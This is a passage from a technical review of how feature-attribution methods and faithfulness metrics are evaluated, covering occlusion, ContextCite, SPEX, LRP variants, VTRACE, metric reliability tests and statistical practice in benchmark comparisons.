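To explain one sentence of the response, they hold the earlier sentences fixed and use only the probability of that sentence. This probability depends on the exact wording, so it can fall a long way if removing a passage leads the model to give the same answer in different words.

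They also distinguish the sources that led a model to write a statement from the sources that support it. If the model misreads a sentence in an article, a faithful attribution should point to that sentence, although the sentence would be a poor citation for the statement.

Researchers remove text in several ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete whole sentences. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces words with a placeholder token. Other researchers replace the token's internal representation with zeros or block the model's attention to it. Removal can change the meaning of the remaining text. For example, deleting "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" gives a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

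Exact methods require a lot of computation on long inputs. For a context of 98 sentences, leave-one-out (occlusion applied to one sentence at a time) needs 98 extra runs of the model, while an exact Shapley value needs $2^{98}$. Scoring groups of features adds to the computation, because 100 features form about 75 million groups of five. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation for leave-one-out by scoring larger blocks of text before smaller ones and by using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources.

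### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two scores from research on text classifiers correspond roughly to deletion and insertion. If $T$ is the set of tokens that a method ranks highest, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }T),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(T\text{ alone})$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the output falls when the chosen tokens are removed, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone nearly reproduce the output. Suppose a classifier gives "a dull, lifeless film" a 95% probability of being a negative review, and still gives 90% when only one of the two adjectives is present. An explanation that selects only "dull" has good sufficiency (0.05) but poor comprehensiveness (also 0.05), because "lifeless" keeps the probability high when "dull" is removed.

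Removing tokens outright can produce unnatural inputs, so later "soft" versions keep or remove each token at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score. In the version that *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* examines, $H$ is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after a change to the input:

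$$\text{soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\,H_{\text{empty}}-H_{\text{keep}})}{H_{\text{empty}}},\qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness}=\frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_{\text{empty}}}$$

$H_{\text{keep}}$ comes from keeping each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, $H_{\text{remove}}$ from removing it with that probability, and $H_{\text{empty}}$ from replacing the whole input with zeros. Higher is better for both scores.

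### Holding the amount of retained text fixed

The soft scores depend on the size of a method's attributions as well as their order. For example, suppose one method gives the words in a four-word text the scores (0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01), which keep one word on average, and another gives them (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), which keep 1.6. Both methods rank the words identically, but the second passes more text to the model and will tend to get a better sufficiency score.

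Huang and Chan, who wrote the study, correct for this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For a target of 0.25, $\alpha$ is 1 for the first method in the example and 2 for the second. Both then have the same scores, so they get the same test result. The corrected result is the area under the curve as $\pi$ goes from 5% to 95%.

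The table shows soft sufficiency for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on IMDb film reviews. "Attention" means the attention weights in the last layer. Value Zeroing replaces a token's representation with zeros and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, is Huang and Chan's own method.

| Method | Words kept on average | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
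| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

After the correction, random scores drop from second place to last, while attention and Value Zeroing rise from the bottom two places to the top two. The rank correlation between the original score and the number of words kept is about 0.83, so the original test mostly measured how much text each method left in. The bias is less clear for comprehensiveness, where random scores did no better than most methods even before the correction.

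The finding casts doubt on earlier comparisons that used the uncorrected scores. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa text classifier and found DeepLIFT the most faithful, particularly on the soft scores. DeepLIFT's lead may come partly from the size of its attributions. SHAP agreed best with the words human annotators had marked.

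#### Does Grad-ELLM lead?

Grad-ELLM had the best average corrected comprehensiveness across five datasets, covering sentiment, yes/no questions and open-ended text, on both the Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The Llama result depends on BoolQ, the yes/no dataset, where scores range from about 1.6 to 2.4, compared with less than 0.9 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552) all average higher than Grad-ELLM (0.550). On Mistral, Grad-ELLM leads DeepLIFT by 0.520 to 0.517.

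Huang and Chan also tried five layer counts for Grad-ELLM and kept the best for each dataset and model, while they ran most of the other methods with default settings. In a variant of the test that stops the model from redirecting its attention after tokens are removed, Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine methods on Llama.

No method consistently scored best on corrected sufficiency. DeepLIFT had the best average on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, gradient times input and the plain gradient tied for best on Mistral, and attention was best on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

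Random scores are still competitive with attribution methods on comprehensiveness. For Mistral on SST2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, they beat all eight methods. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ exceeds about 0.5, and are unsure whether this is because the model needs more context or because the methods rank their top tokens in the wrong order.

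### Leave-one-out as the standard for LRP

Another way to judge a fast method is to check how well it reproduces a slower one. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, using leave-one-out as the standard.

The versions differ in how they handle attention. A transformer's attention layer multiplies values, which carry the information, by attention weights that set how much each token draws on the others. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, while CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values.

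Equal splitting has an odd consequence when three numbers multiply. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24:

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, computed as $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal splitting, computed as $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two networks compute the same function, yet AttnLRP ranks $x_3$ first in one and $x_1$ first in the other. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised this objection against LRP, and the example extends it to the multiplications inside attention. The objection holds even if one rejects leave-one-out, because changing the order of multiplication shouldn't change the explanation of the function.

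To see whether this happens in trained networks, You et al. built two small attention networks that share the same weights and differ only in the order of multiplication. On handwritten digits, AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, when it should have been 1. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

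The main test used BERT-base, an older transformer that classifies text, on SST sentences and the longer IMDb reviews. In the table, "removal gain" means the symmetric relevance gain, the difference between the two removal orders.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal gain | IMDb, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDb, removal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
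| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

(Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together.)

CP-LRP matches leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP on SST, but the two are practically tied on IMDb. You and colleagues find most of the SST difference in the middle and later layers. They attribute it to the softmax step, which turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. AttnLRP approximates this step by its slope at the actual input. When several large raw scores are nearly equal, the slope poorly predicts what would happen if one token were removed.

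The way You et al. scale the maps may also distort the correlations. They divide each map by the sum of its scores so that the scores add up to 1. If the sum is negative, this reverses the sign of every score and therefore the sign of the correlation. Integrated Gradients often produces negative sums, so its near-zero average correlations are hard to interpret.

### Is leave-one-out a fair standard?

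The removal gains in the same table are evidence against treating leave-one-out as the right answer. On IMDb, both versions of LRP have about twice the removal gain of leave-one-out. On SST, AttnLRP has the best removal gain but less than half of CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out, so a reader would choose a different method depending on which measure they trusted.

Interactions between words are a likely reason. Leave-one-out, like other forms of occlusion, misses redundant evidence, and long reviews are repetitive. If a review contains "dreadful", "boring" and "a waste of money", all three may get small scores because removing any one leaves the other two. A removal test takes away many words together, so a method that recognises all three does better.

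Leave-one-out is correct by definition for a single removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that no method can beat it when the test removes only the top source, but that this is not guaranteed when the test removes three or five. It is therefore a fair standard for judging the effect of removing one word, but it is biased when the goal is to find all the evidence behind an answer. Measuring the effects of removing many different groups of sources would be a better standard for that goal.

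### A linear surrogate for long contexts

ContextCite measures such effects. It works much like LIME, with sentences as the features:

1. Delete a random half, on average, of the context's sentences and record the probability of the original response. Repeat this with different random deletions.
2. Convert each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, with a penalty (the LASSO) that pushes most of the weights to zero.
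4. Use the weights as the attribution scores.

The penalty lets the method use fewer runs than the context has sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few of those sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain a statement about the weather in Antarctica with 32 runs, although the context has 98 sentences. Two sentences account for most of the response, and the effect of removing both is nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

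The conversion to log-odds affects how linear the model appears. Suppose the log-odds of a response are −4 without two key sentences, and each sentence adds 2. The sentences do not interact in log-odds, but they do in probabilities. The probability of the response rises from 1.8% with neither sentence to 11.9% with one and 50% with both, so each sentence alone adds about 10 percentage points and the pair adds 48. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree about whether sentences interact only because one explains log-odds and the other explains probabilities. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses log-odds for the same surrogate because a weighted sum has no upper or lower limit, while a probability does.

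*AttriBoT* describes ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out, which is right only when the sentences don't interact. Without the penalty and with enough runs, each weight in ContextCite's surrogate equals a sentence's average effect over random contexts, whereas leave-one-out measures the sentence's effect when all the others are present. Redundant sentences therefore get some credit from the surrogate but none from leave-one-out.

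#### How well the surrogate predicts the model

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples per dataset. The tasks were summarizing news articles (CNN DailyMail), answering questions about a single Wikipedia article (TyDi QA) and answering questions that need facts from several documents (HotpotQA). They measured how much the response's log-probability dropped after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. For a second measure, the linear datamodeling score, they removed random groups of sentences and computed the rank correlation between the response's actual probability and the total attribution score of the remaining sentences.

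With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradient size and the similarity in meaning between each source and the response. Attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi-3-mini, another model of modest size. If the methods had been compared only on Llama, attention would have looked like the better choice because it needs much less computation.

A high rank correlation shows that the surrogate puts the altered contexts in roughly the right order. The model may still be far from linear, because the surrogate can get the order right even if its estimate of every joint effect is the wrong size. The test also removes random groups of sentences, just as ContextCite's fitting step does, so it favours ContextCite over methods that weren't fitted on such contexts.

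### What interactions add

In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words credit both "never" and "fails" with making the review positive. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, also scores groups of words and reports that the pair acts together. It describes the model's output for every possible set $S$ of masked words as a sum over groups $T$:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

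The coefficient $F(T)$ is large when the words in $T$ have a joint effect that smaller groups don't explain. There are $2^n$ coefficients for $n$ words, but nearly all are close to zero. SPEX uses decoding techniques from telecommunications to find the large ones without checking every group.

To compare such an explanation with a linear one, researchers mask random sets of features and measure the share of the variation in the output that each explanation predicts:

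$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(\hat f(S)-f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(f(S)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the explanation's prediction and $\bar f$ the average output. The formula gives a sense of how much a weighted sum can miss. If an output is 1 when $k$ particular sentences are all present and 0 otherwise, and each sentence has an even chance of removal, the best possible weighted sum reaches

$$R^2=\frac{k}{2^k-1}$$

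Suppose a model answers correctly only when every sentence it needs is in the context, and each sentence is independently kept with probability 0.5. The best linear surrogate then explains a share of the variance in correctness equal to 1 if the answer needs one sentence, 0.67 if it needs two and 0.43 if it needs three. A question that needs three facts is therefore a much harder test of a linear surrogate than one that needs a single fact.

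Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT, a small classifier, on film-review sentiment, and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama on HotpotQA and DROP. DROP questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic over a paragraph. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output up to about 20% better than single-feature methods. On short inputs, older methods that check every group of features did about as well, but their running time grew rapidly with input length.

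The drawback of SPEX is that it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by fitting a tree ensemble to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracting the interactions from the trees. This works because large groups of features with a joint effect usually contain smaller groups that also have one. In simulations where the interactions lacked this structure, the trees did worse.

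The comparison in *ProxySPEX* is also more informative about nonlinearity, because its linear baseline is the LASSO, the kind of surrogate ContextCite uses. SHAP would have been a weak baseline, since its scores can predict masked outputs worse than a constant does. On average, ProxySPEX's $R^2$ was 15% to 25% higher than the LASSO's, and the gap widened with more runs because the LASSO stopped improving. The original SPEX matched the LASSO only with the largest numbers of runs, so modelling interactions with too little data can be worse than ignoring them. In a test that removed the most influential features, SPEX beat the LASSO only on sentiment.

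#### Where a linear surrogate is enough

| Task | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Summarising a news article; questions about one article | A linear surrogate finds the main sentences with 32 runs. Neither SPEX study tested these tasks. |
| HotpotQA, facts from several documents | A linear surrogate finds the main sentences, but ProxySPEX identifies more influential ones. |
| DROP, counting and arithmetic | ProxySPEX beats the linear surrogate. SPEX does not when runs are limited. |
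| Film-review sentiment | Both interaction methods beat the linear surrogate. |
| Matching images and captions (CLIP) | ProxySPEX beats the linear surrogate. SPEX does not when runs are limited. |

The two findings on HotpotQA are compatible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the order of the effects, used log-odds and explained single sentences, while Butler and colleagues scored the size of the effects and explained the whole answer. Butler and colleagues also used at least about 1,300 runs for a context of 100 sentences, some 40 times the 32 that ContextCite needed. Someone limited to 32 runs has little choice but to use the linear surrogate.

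HotpotQA also provides human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the labels don't record which sentences work together, so they can't be used to confirm that the interactions are right.

### Reasoning about images

Vision-language models take an image and a question and often write out their reasoning before answering. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attribution methods on six benchmarks of visual reasoning, including mathematics problems, university exam questions and puzzles. VTRACE, the one method of the eight that the paper proposed, came first on every benchmark.

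Each method explains the same fixed response, including its reasoning. The test divides the ranked tokens into 20 groups, then removes or restores one group at a time. To remove tokens, it blurs image patches and replaces words with padding. One setting ranks only the image patches, and the other ranks patches and words together.

VTRACE scores how much each token contributes to every later one, then adds up all the paths from an input token to the response, including those through the written reasoning. In one example, the decisive clue was an officer's cap, which ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contributions alone and 2nd when all paths were counted.

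VTRACE's final step rescales the image scores against the word scores. To set the scale, VTRACE masks the image, the text and then both, and measures how far the response's likelihood falls. This step resembles the test itself but explains little of VTRACE's lead. Without it, VTRACE's average insertion score for patches and words together falls only from 0.610 to 0.602. When the test covers only image patches, the step cannot change their order, and VTRACE still leads.

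Yuan and colleagues also split the results by whether the model's answer was correct. For each score, the table compares VTRACE with the best other method. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Tokens ranked | Score | Correct answers, best other | Correct answers, VTRACE | Incorrect answers, best other | Incorrect answers, VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Insertion | 0.590 | 0.644 | 0.603 | 0.636 |
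| Image | Deletion | 0.377 | 0.333 | 0.424 | 0.398 |
| Image and text | Insertion | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.605 | 0.640 |
| Image and text | Deletion | 0.209 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.176 |

VTRACE leads in every row, but by less when the answer is wrong, which matters because that is when users most need an explanation. The table reports only the best of the other seven methods, as "best other", so it doesn't show whether their ranking changes with correctness.

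The benchmark affects the order of AttnLRP, Attention Rollout and FlashTrace, which follows contributions through a limited number of reasoning steps. For insertion on image patches, each of the three methods came second on two of the six benchmarks.

The study doesn't include a random ranking, which would have helped in interpreting the scores of its weakest method, ReAGent. This method, which swaps tokens for plausible alternatives, scored 0.505 on insertion and 0.458 on deletion for the images in MMStar, a general visual benchmark. A random order scores about the same on insertion as on deletion before a smoothing step in the test raises the first and lowers the second, so ReAGent may be close to chance.

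### Model size and access

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Apart from BERT-sized classifiers and CLIP, nearly all the models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, including the three vision-language models in Yuan and colleagues' study. The only much larger model with published weights is the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which Huang and Chan ran in a compressed 4-bit form. These rankings may not hold for models many times larger, since attention alone was useful on Llama-3-8B but poor on Phi-3-mini.

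Outsiders also cannot run every method on a closed model. Gradient-based methods, LRP, attention, Grad-ELLM and VTRACE need the model's internals, which companies that sell access through an interface don't provide. Leave-one-out, ContextCite, SHAP and SPEX need only outputs, but those outputs must include token probabilities, and each explanation can take dozens to thousands of paid queries.

Kang and colleagues explained the answers of one closed model, GPT-4o mini, to a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". Using SPEX, they found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which fits the suspicion that it was repeating the answer to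 the familiar puzzle. The test used a single prompt, chosen because the model fails on it. It shows that SPEX can run on a closed model, but not how its explanations compare with those of other methods on such models.

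## Tests of the metrics, the statistics and the value to users

The result of comparing attribution methods depends on the metric, and researchers have many to choose from. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The metrics cover seven properties, including fidelity (the survey's term for faithfulness), simplicity, plausibility to people and stability under small changes. An earlier version of the survey (2025) notes that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. A score of 0.6 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another method or of a random map.

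With this much choice, an author can often find a metric that suits a favoured method. According to *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), an author can even define a common perturbation metric so that SHAP or LIME gets a perfect score.

### Reliability and validity

A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Checking the validity of a faithfulness metric requires ground truth. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, therefore tested reliability, because an unreliable metric cannot be valid. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods, and measured how far the examiners agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

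$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random.

The study used one convolutional network and all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It compared the size of the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP). A Sobel edge filter served as an uninformed baseline. The table gives alpha for three metrics, the first two of which remove up to 100 pixels.

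| Metric | Average colour, with edge filter | Average colour, without | Random colours, with edge filter | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, highest first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Removal, lowest first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with single-pixel effects | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Psychologists often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and every value here is lower. The edge filter raised alpha by about 0.1 for highest-first removal, because it ranked consistently low across images, but made almost no difference for lowest-first removal.

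A low alpha is a serious problem for someone who wants the best explanation of one image. It matters less to someone choosing a method for a whole dataset, because averages over 10,000 images can be precise even when single images disagree. Tomsett and colleagues got very precise averages, but these also conflicted, ranking the methods differently depending on the removal order and the replacement colour. With highest-first removal, gradient times input ranked first when the average colour was used, and SHAP ranked first with random colours. With lowest-first removal, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition ranked at the top and gradient times input ranked last.

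They suggest two causes. The first is that painting the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, and painting a flat area removes little information. Edge-like maps rank flat areas lowest, so they do well in lowest-first removal. The second is that some methods give negative scores. For these methods, lowest-first removal begins with the evidence against the class, which should raise the network's output. But the network was already over 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its output could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with confidence of at most 80%, the methods with negative scores beat random removal.

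### Stress tests for metrics

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics by disturbing the images or the network's weights. Their framework, MetaQuantus, applies disturbances too small to change the predicted class and others large enough to change it. A metric's overall score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- after a small disturbance, the average p-value of a test for a change in the metric's scores
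- after a small disturbance, the share of attribution methods that keep their rank
- after a large disturbance, 1 minus the average p-value
- after a large disturbance, the share of scores that get worse

None of the ten metrics tested scored close to 1 on ImageNet. Pixel flipping scored 0.698, and faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of pixels, scored 0.480. Faithfulness correlation was especially bad at keeping ranks the same after small disturbances, scoring 0.34 for changes to the images and 0.33 for changes to the weights. These scores are no better than chance, because the ImageNet test had only three attribution methods and random ranks would match a third of the time. Pixel flipping kept about 71% of ranks.

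Even a well-behaved metric would score about $(0.5+1+1+1)/4 = 0.875$ rather than 1. The 0.5 is the approximate average p-value when slight noise raises a metric's scores as often as it lowers them, because the p-values then spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of the 20 published values for this part of the score, 15 lie between 0.45 and 0.6.

A useless metric could reach the same figure by ignoring the explanation and returning the network's probability for the original class. Small disturbances would barely change that probability and large ones would lower it, but all attribution methods would get the same score. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that reliability tests cannot establish validity. MetaQuantus can identify a noisy metric, as it did with faithfulness correlation, but a high MetaQuantus score is weak evidence that a metric measures faithfulness.

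Diagnosticity comes closer to a test of validity. It measures how often a metric gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations when the experimenter knows which one that is. A metric that ignores the explanations would do no better than chance. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the idea to natural-language explanations by editing language models so that the reason for an answer is known. A metric's diagnosticity depends on how hard the pairs are, because telling a good explanation from a random one is easier than ranking two good methods.

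### From one dataset to another

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues applied a wider set of metrics to eight image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They report 14 attribution methods in the text but list 17 in their table. For each dataset, they trained or downloaded one network and scored explanations of 256 correctly classified images.

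Paired t-tests, corrected for the number of methods, compared each method with a random map of the same image on every metric. On MNIST, most methods beat random maps on nearly every metric. On FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, Grad-CAM and its relatives, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and several others did much worse than the rest.

Direct comparisons between methods also gave different results on different datasets. DeepSHAP, which needs far more computation than DeepLIFT, beat it on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images for most metrics, but lost to it on most MNIST images for almost every metric. XRAI, a region-based version of Integrated Gradients, passed the weight-randomisation check on MNIST, the only dataset its inventors had used for the check, but failed it on others.

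These results are good evidence that a ranking from one benchmark may not hold elsewhere. The changes may not come from the images alone, because the small, medium and large images each had a different network architecture. MNIST and FashionMNIST share an architecture, but each had only one trained network, so some of the difference between them could come from the random start of training.

Gevaert and colleagues found strong correlations between versions of the same metric that use different replacement values, and recommend choosing one value instead of testing many. But they correlated scores across images separately for each method, which gives little evidence about whether two metrics rank the methods the same way. Their finding therefore need not conflict with the experiments in which the replacement value changed which method scored best. Suppose one metric gives method A scores of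 0.2 and 0.8 on two images and method B 0.3 and 0.9, while another metric swaps the two methods' scores. The metrics correlate perfectly across images for each method but rank the methods in opposite orders. The same problem weakens their advice to save computation by using only one removal order.

### When disagreement is not an error

Two reliable metrics can still disagree because they test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite rankings.

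Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations differently even when both metrics are measured without error. For the loan applicant with salary 1, savings 3 and credit history 2, one explanation names only salary and another names only credit history. Missing columns are set to zero. Salary alone gives an output of 0 and credit history alone gives 0.6, so the credit history explanation scores better on sufficiency. Removing salary lowers the output from 1.6 to 0.6, while removing credit history lowers it only to 1.0, so the salary explanation scores better on comprehensiveness.

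Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators must justify three choices: what claim about the model the explanation is taken to make, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must list their principal reasons for refusing credit. One bank's proposed procedure picks the reasons with the highest average Shapley contributions. The legal setting justifies some of the choices in this procedure but leaves others open. Their framework makes those choices explicit but will not always select one metric.

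Metrics can also disagree because of noise, and a benchmark can often help distinguish this from a difference in what they measure. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanations of models that read documents, found that infidelity and a monotonicity metric did not correlate with other faithfulness metrics. Neither could reliably separate the attribution methods either, which suggests noise. A metric that disagrees with the others but clearly separates the methods on many inputs is more likely to be measuring something different. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) recommends reporting such conflicts instead of reducing them to one favourable conclusion.

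### Recent repairs

*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) addresses two faults in existing tests. Infidelity relies on random perturbations, so its scores are noisy unless the model is run many times. Ordinary removal tests need fewer runs but can penalise correct gradient explanations. For $2a+3b$ at $(4, -1)$, the plain gradient correctly ranks $b$ first because its slope is larger, but replacing $b$ with zero raises the output from 5 to 8. A removal test counts the ranking as a mistake because the output did not fall.

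In their metric, the sign of the attribution and the direction of the replacement determine whether the output should rise or fall. Here $b$ has a positive slope and its value increases, so the rise in the output counts as a success. The metric uses no random sampling, and it cut the average running time on images of skin lesions from 4,925 to 594 seconds.

Iselborn and colleagues tested the new metric on 4,744 explanations of linear and nonlinear models, for skin lesions and loan data. The ordinary test had scored the plain gradient barely above random attributions, even on linear models. With the new metric, Integrated Gradients tended to score better without its final multiplication by the input, the opposite of the ordinary test's result. The two versions therefore measure different things, and Iselborn and colleagues recommend running both. Replacing a feature can also change the input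 by a large amount, and on a nonlinear model the gradient at the original input may not predict the effect.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, explain why ROAR gives good methods poor scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest signed attributions and leaves those with negative ones, which can still carry information about the class. Suppose a feature adds 1 to a network's score for "cat" and 3 to its score for "dog", and the two scores were equal before. The feature lowers the probability of "cat" from 50% to 12%, so it gets a negative attribution for "cat" although it is partly evidence for a cat. Once ROAR removes the stronger evidence, a retrained network can learn to use the feature.

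One proposed test keeps the top features and removes the rest. With Integrated Gradients, retraining on the 10% of features with the highest scores gave over 20% higher accuracy than retraining on the 10% with the lowest. Keeping features also avoids a penalty for redundancy. For example, if a bank's data has two salary columns, one of them in euros, keeping the euro column preserves the accuracy.

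Full retraining would give the same score to an explanation that kept only the dollar column, which the original model never used. Another version reduces this problem by freezing the hidden layers and retraining only the final one. If the hidden layers don't use the dollar column, the new final layer cannot recover it. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this version is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

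### What counts as one observation

Studies usually compare attribution methods on the same inputs, so a statistical test should pair the scores by subtracting one method's score from the other's on each input and analysing the differences. If method A scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three images and method B scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the two sets of scores overlap heavily, but B scores 0.1 higher on every image.

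With enough images, even a trivial difference between two methods becomes statistically significant. Cohen's $d$, a measure of effect size, divides the average difference in their scores by the standard deviation of the differences. For $n$ images, the t statistic is $d\sqrt{n}$. With $d=0.05$ and 10,000 images, it is 5, very strong evidence of a difference. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, the better method wins on only 52% of images. The share of inputs on which a method wins is easier to interpret than a p-value, but readers need both.

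The images are also not independent evidence about a type of network if they all pass through the same trained copy. Suppose the average lead of one method varies between retrained copies with standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and within a copy the lead varies between images with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. With $m$ copies and $n$ images for each, the standard error of the overall lead is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{mn}}$$

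If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_m=0.05$ between networks and $\sigma_i=0.2$ between images, testing one network on 10,000 images gives a standard error of 0.050. Leaving out the variation between networks would give 0.002. Testing five networks on 200 different images each lowers the standard error to 0.023 with a tenth as many explanations. Methods that sample, such as LIME, add another source of variation, so researchers should repeat each explanation with several seeds.

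For a claim about new datasets, the unit of analysis is the dataset. If one method outperforms another on seven of eight independent datasets, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.07, however many images each dataset contains.

Large benchmarks also run many tests. Fourteen methods form 91 pairs, and with 11 metrics that makes 1,001 comparisons. If no method were better than another, about 50 of these comparisons would still have p-values below a threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

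*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) shows why correcting for multiple tests is not enough. It compares attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, four of eight tests remained significant for a linear model and two of seven for a neural network. But SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method gave identical results on the linear model, so three of its four significant tests repeat the same finding.

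### Averaging scores or averaging ranks

As LATEC's results showed, the choice of average can decide the winner. Suppose three methods get these scores on five datasets:

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 2.6 |

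A has the best average score, helped by a large win on the first dataset, and B has the best average rank. If the researcher drops C, the worst method, the average ranks become 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, so A wins on both measures. A's average rank improves because A moves from third to second place on the last two datasets, although the order of A and B stays the same on every dataset.

Averaging a method's scores across datasets makes sense when a gain of 0.1 means the same on every dataset, which is doubtful if one network's outputs have a much wider range than another's. Averaging its ranks avoids that problem, but ranks ignore how far apart the scores are and depend on which other methods the study includes. If a study publishes each method's score on each dataset, readers can check whether both averages put the same method first.

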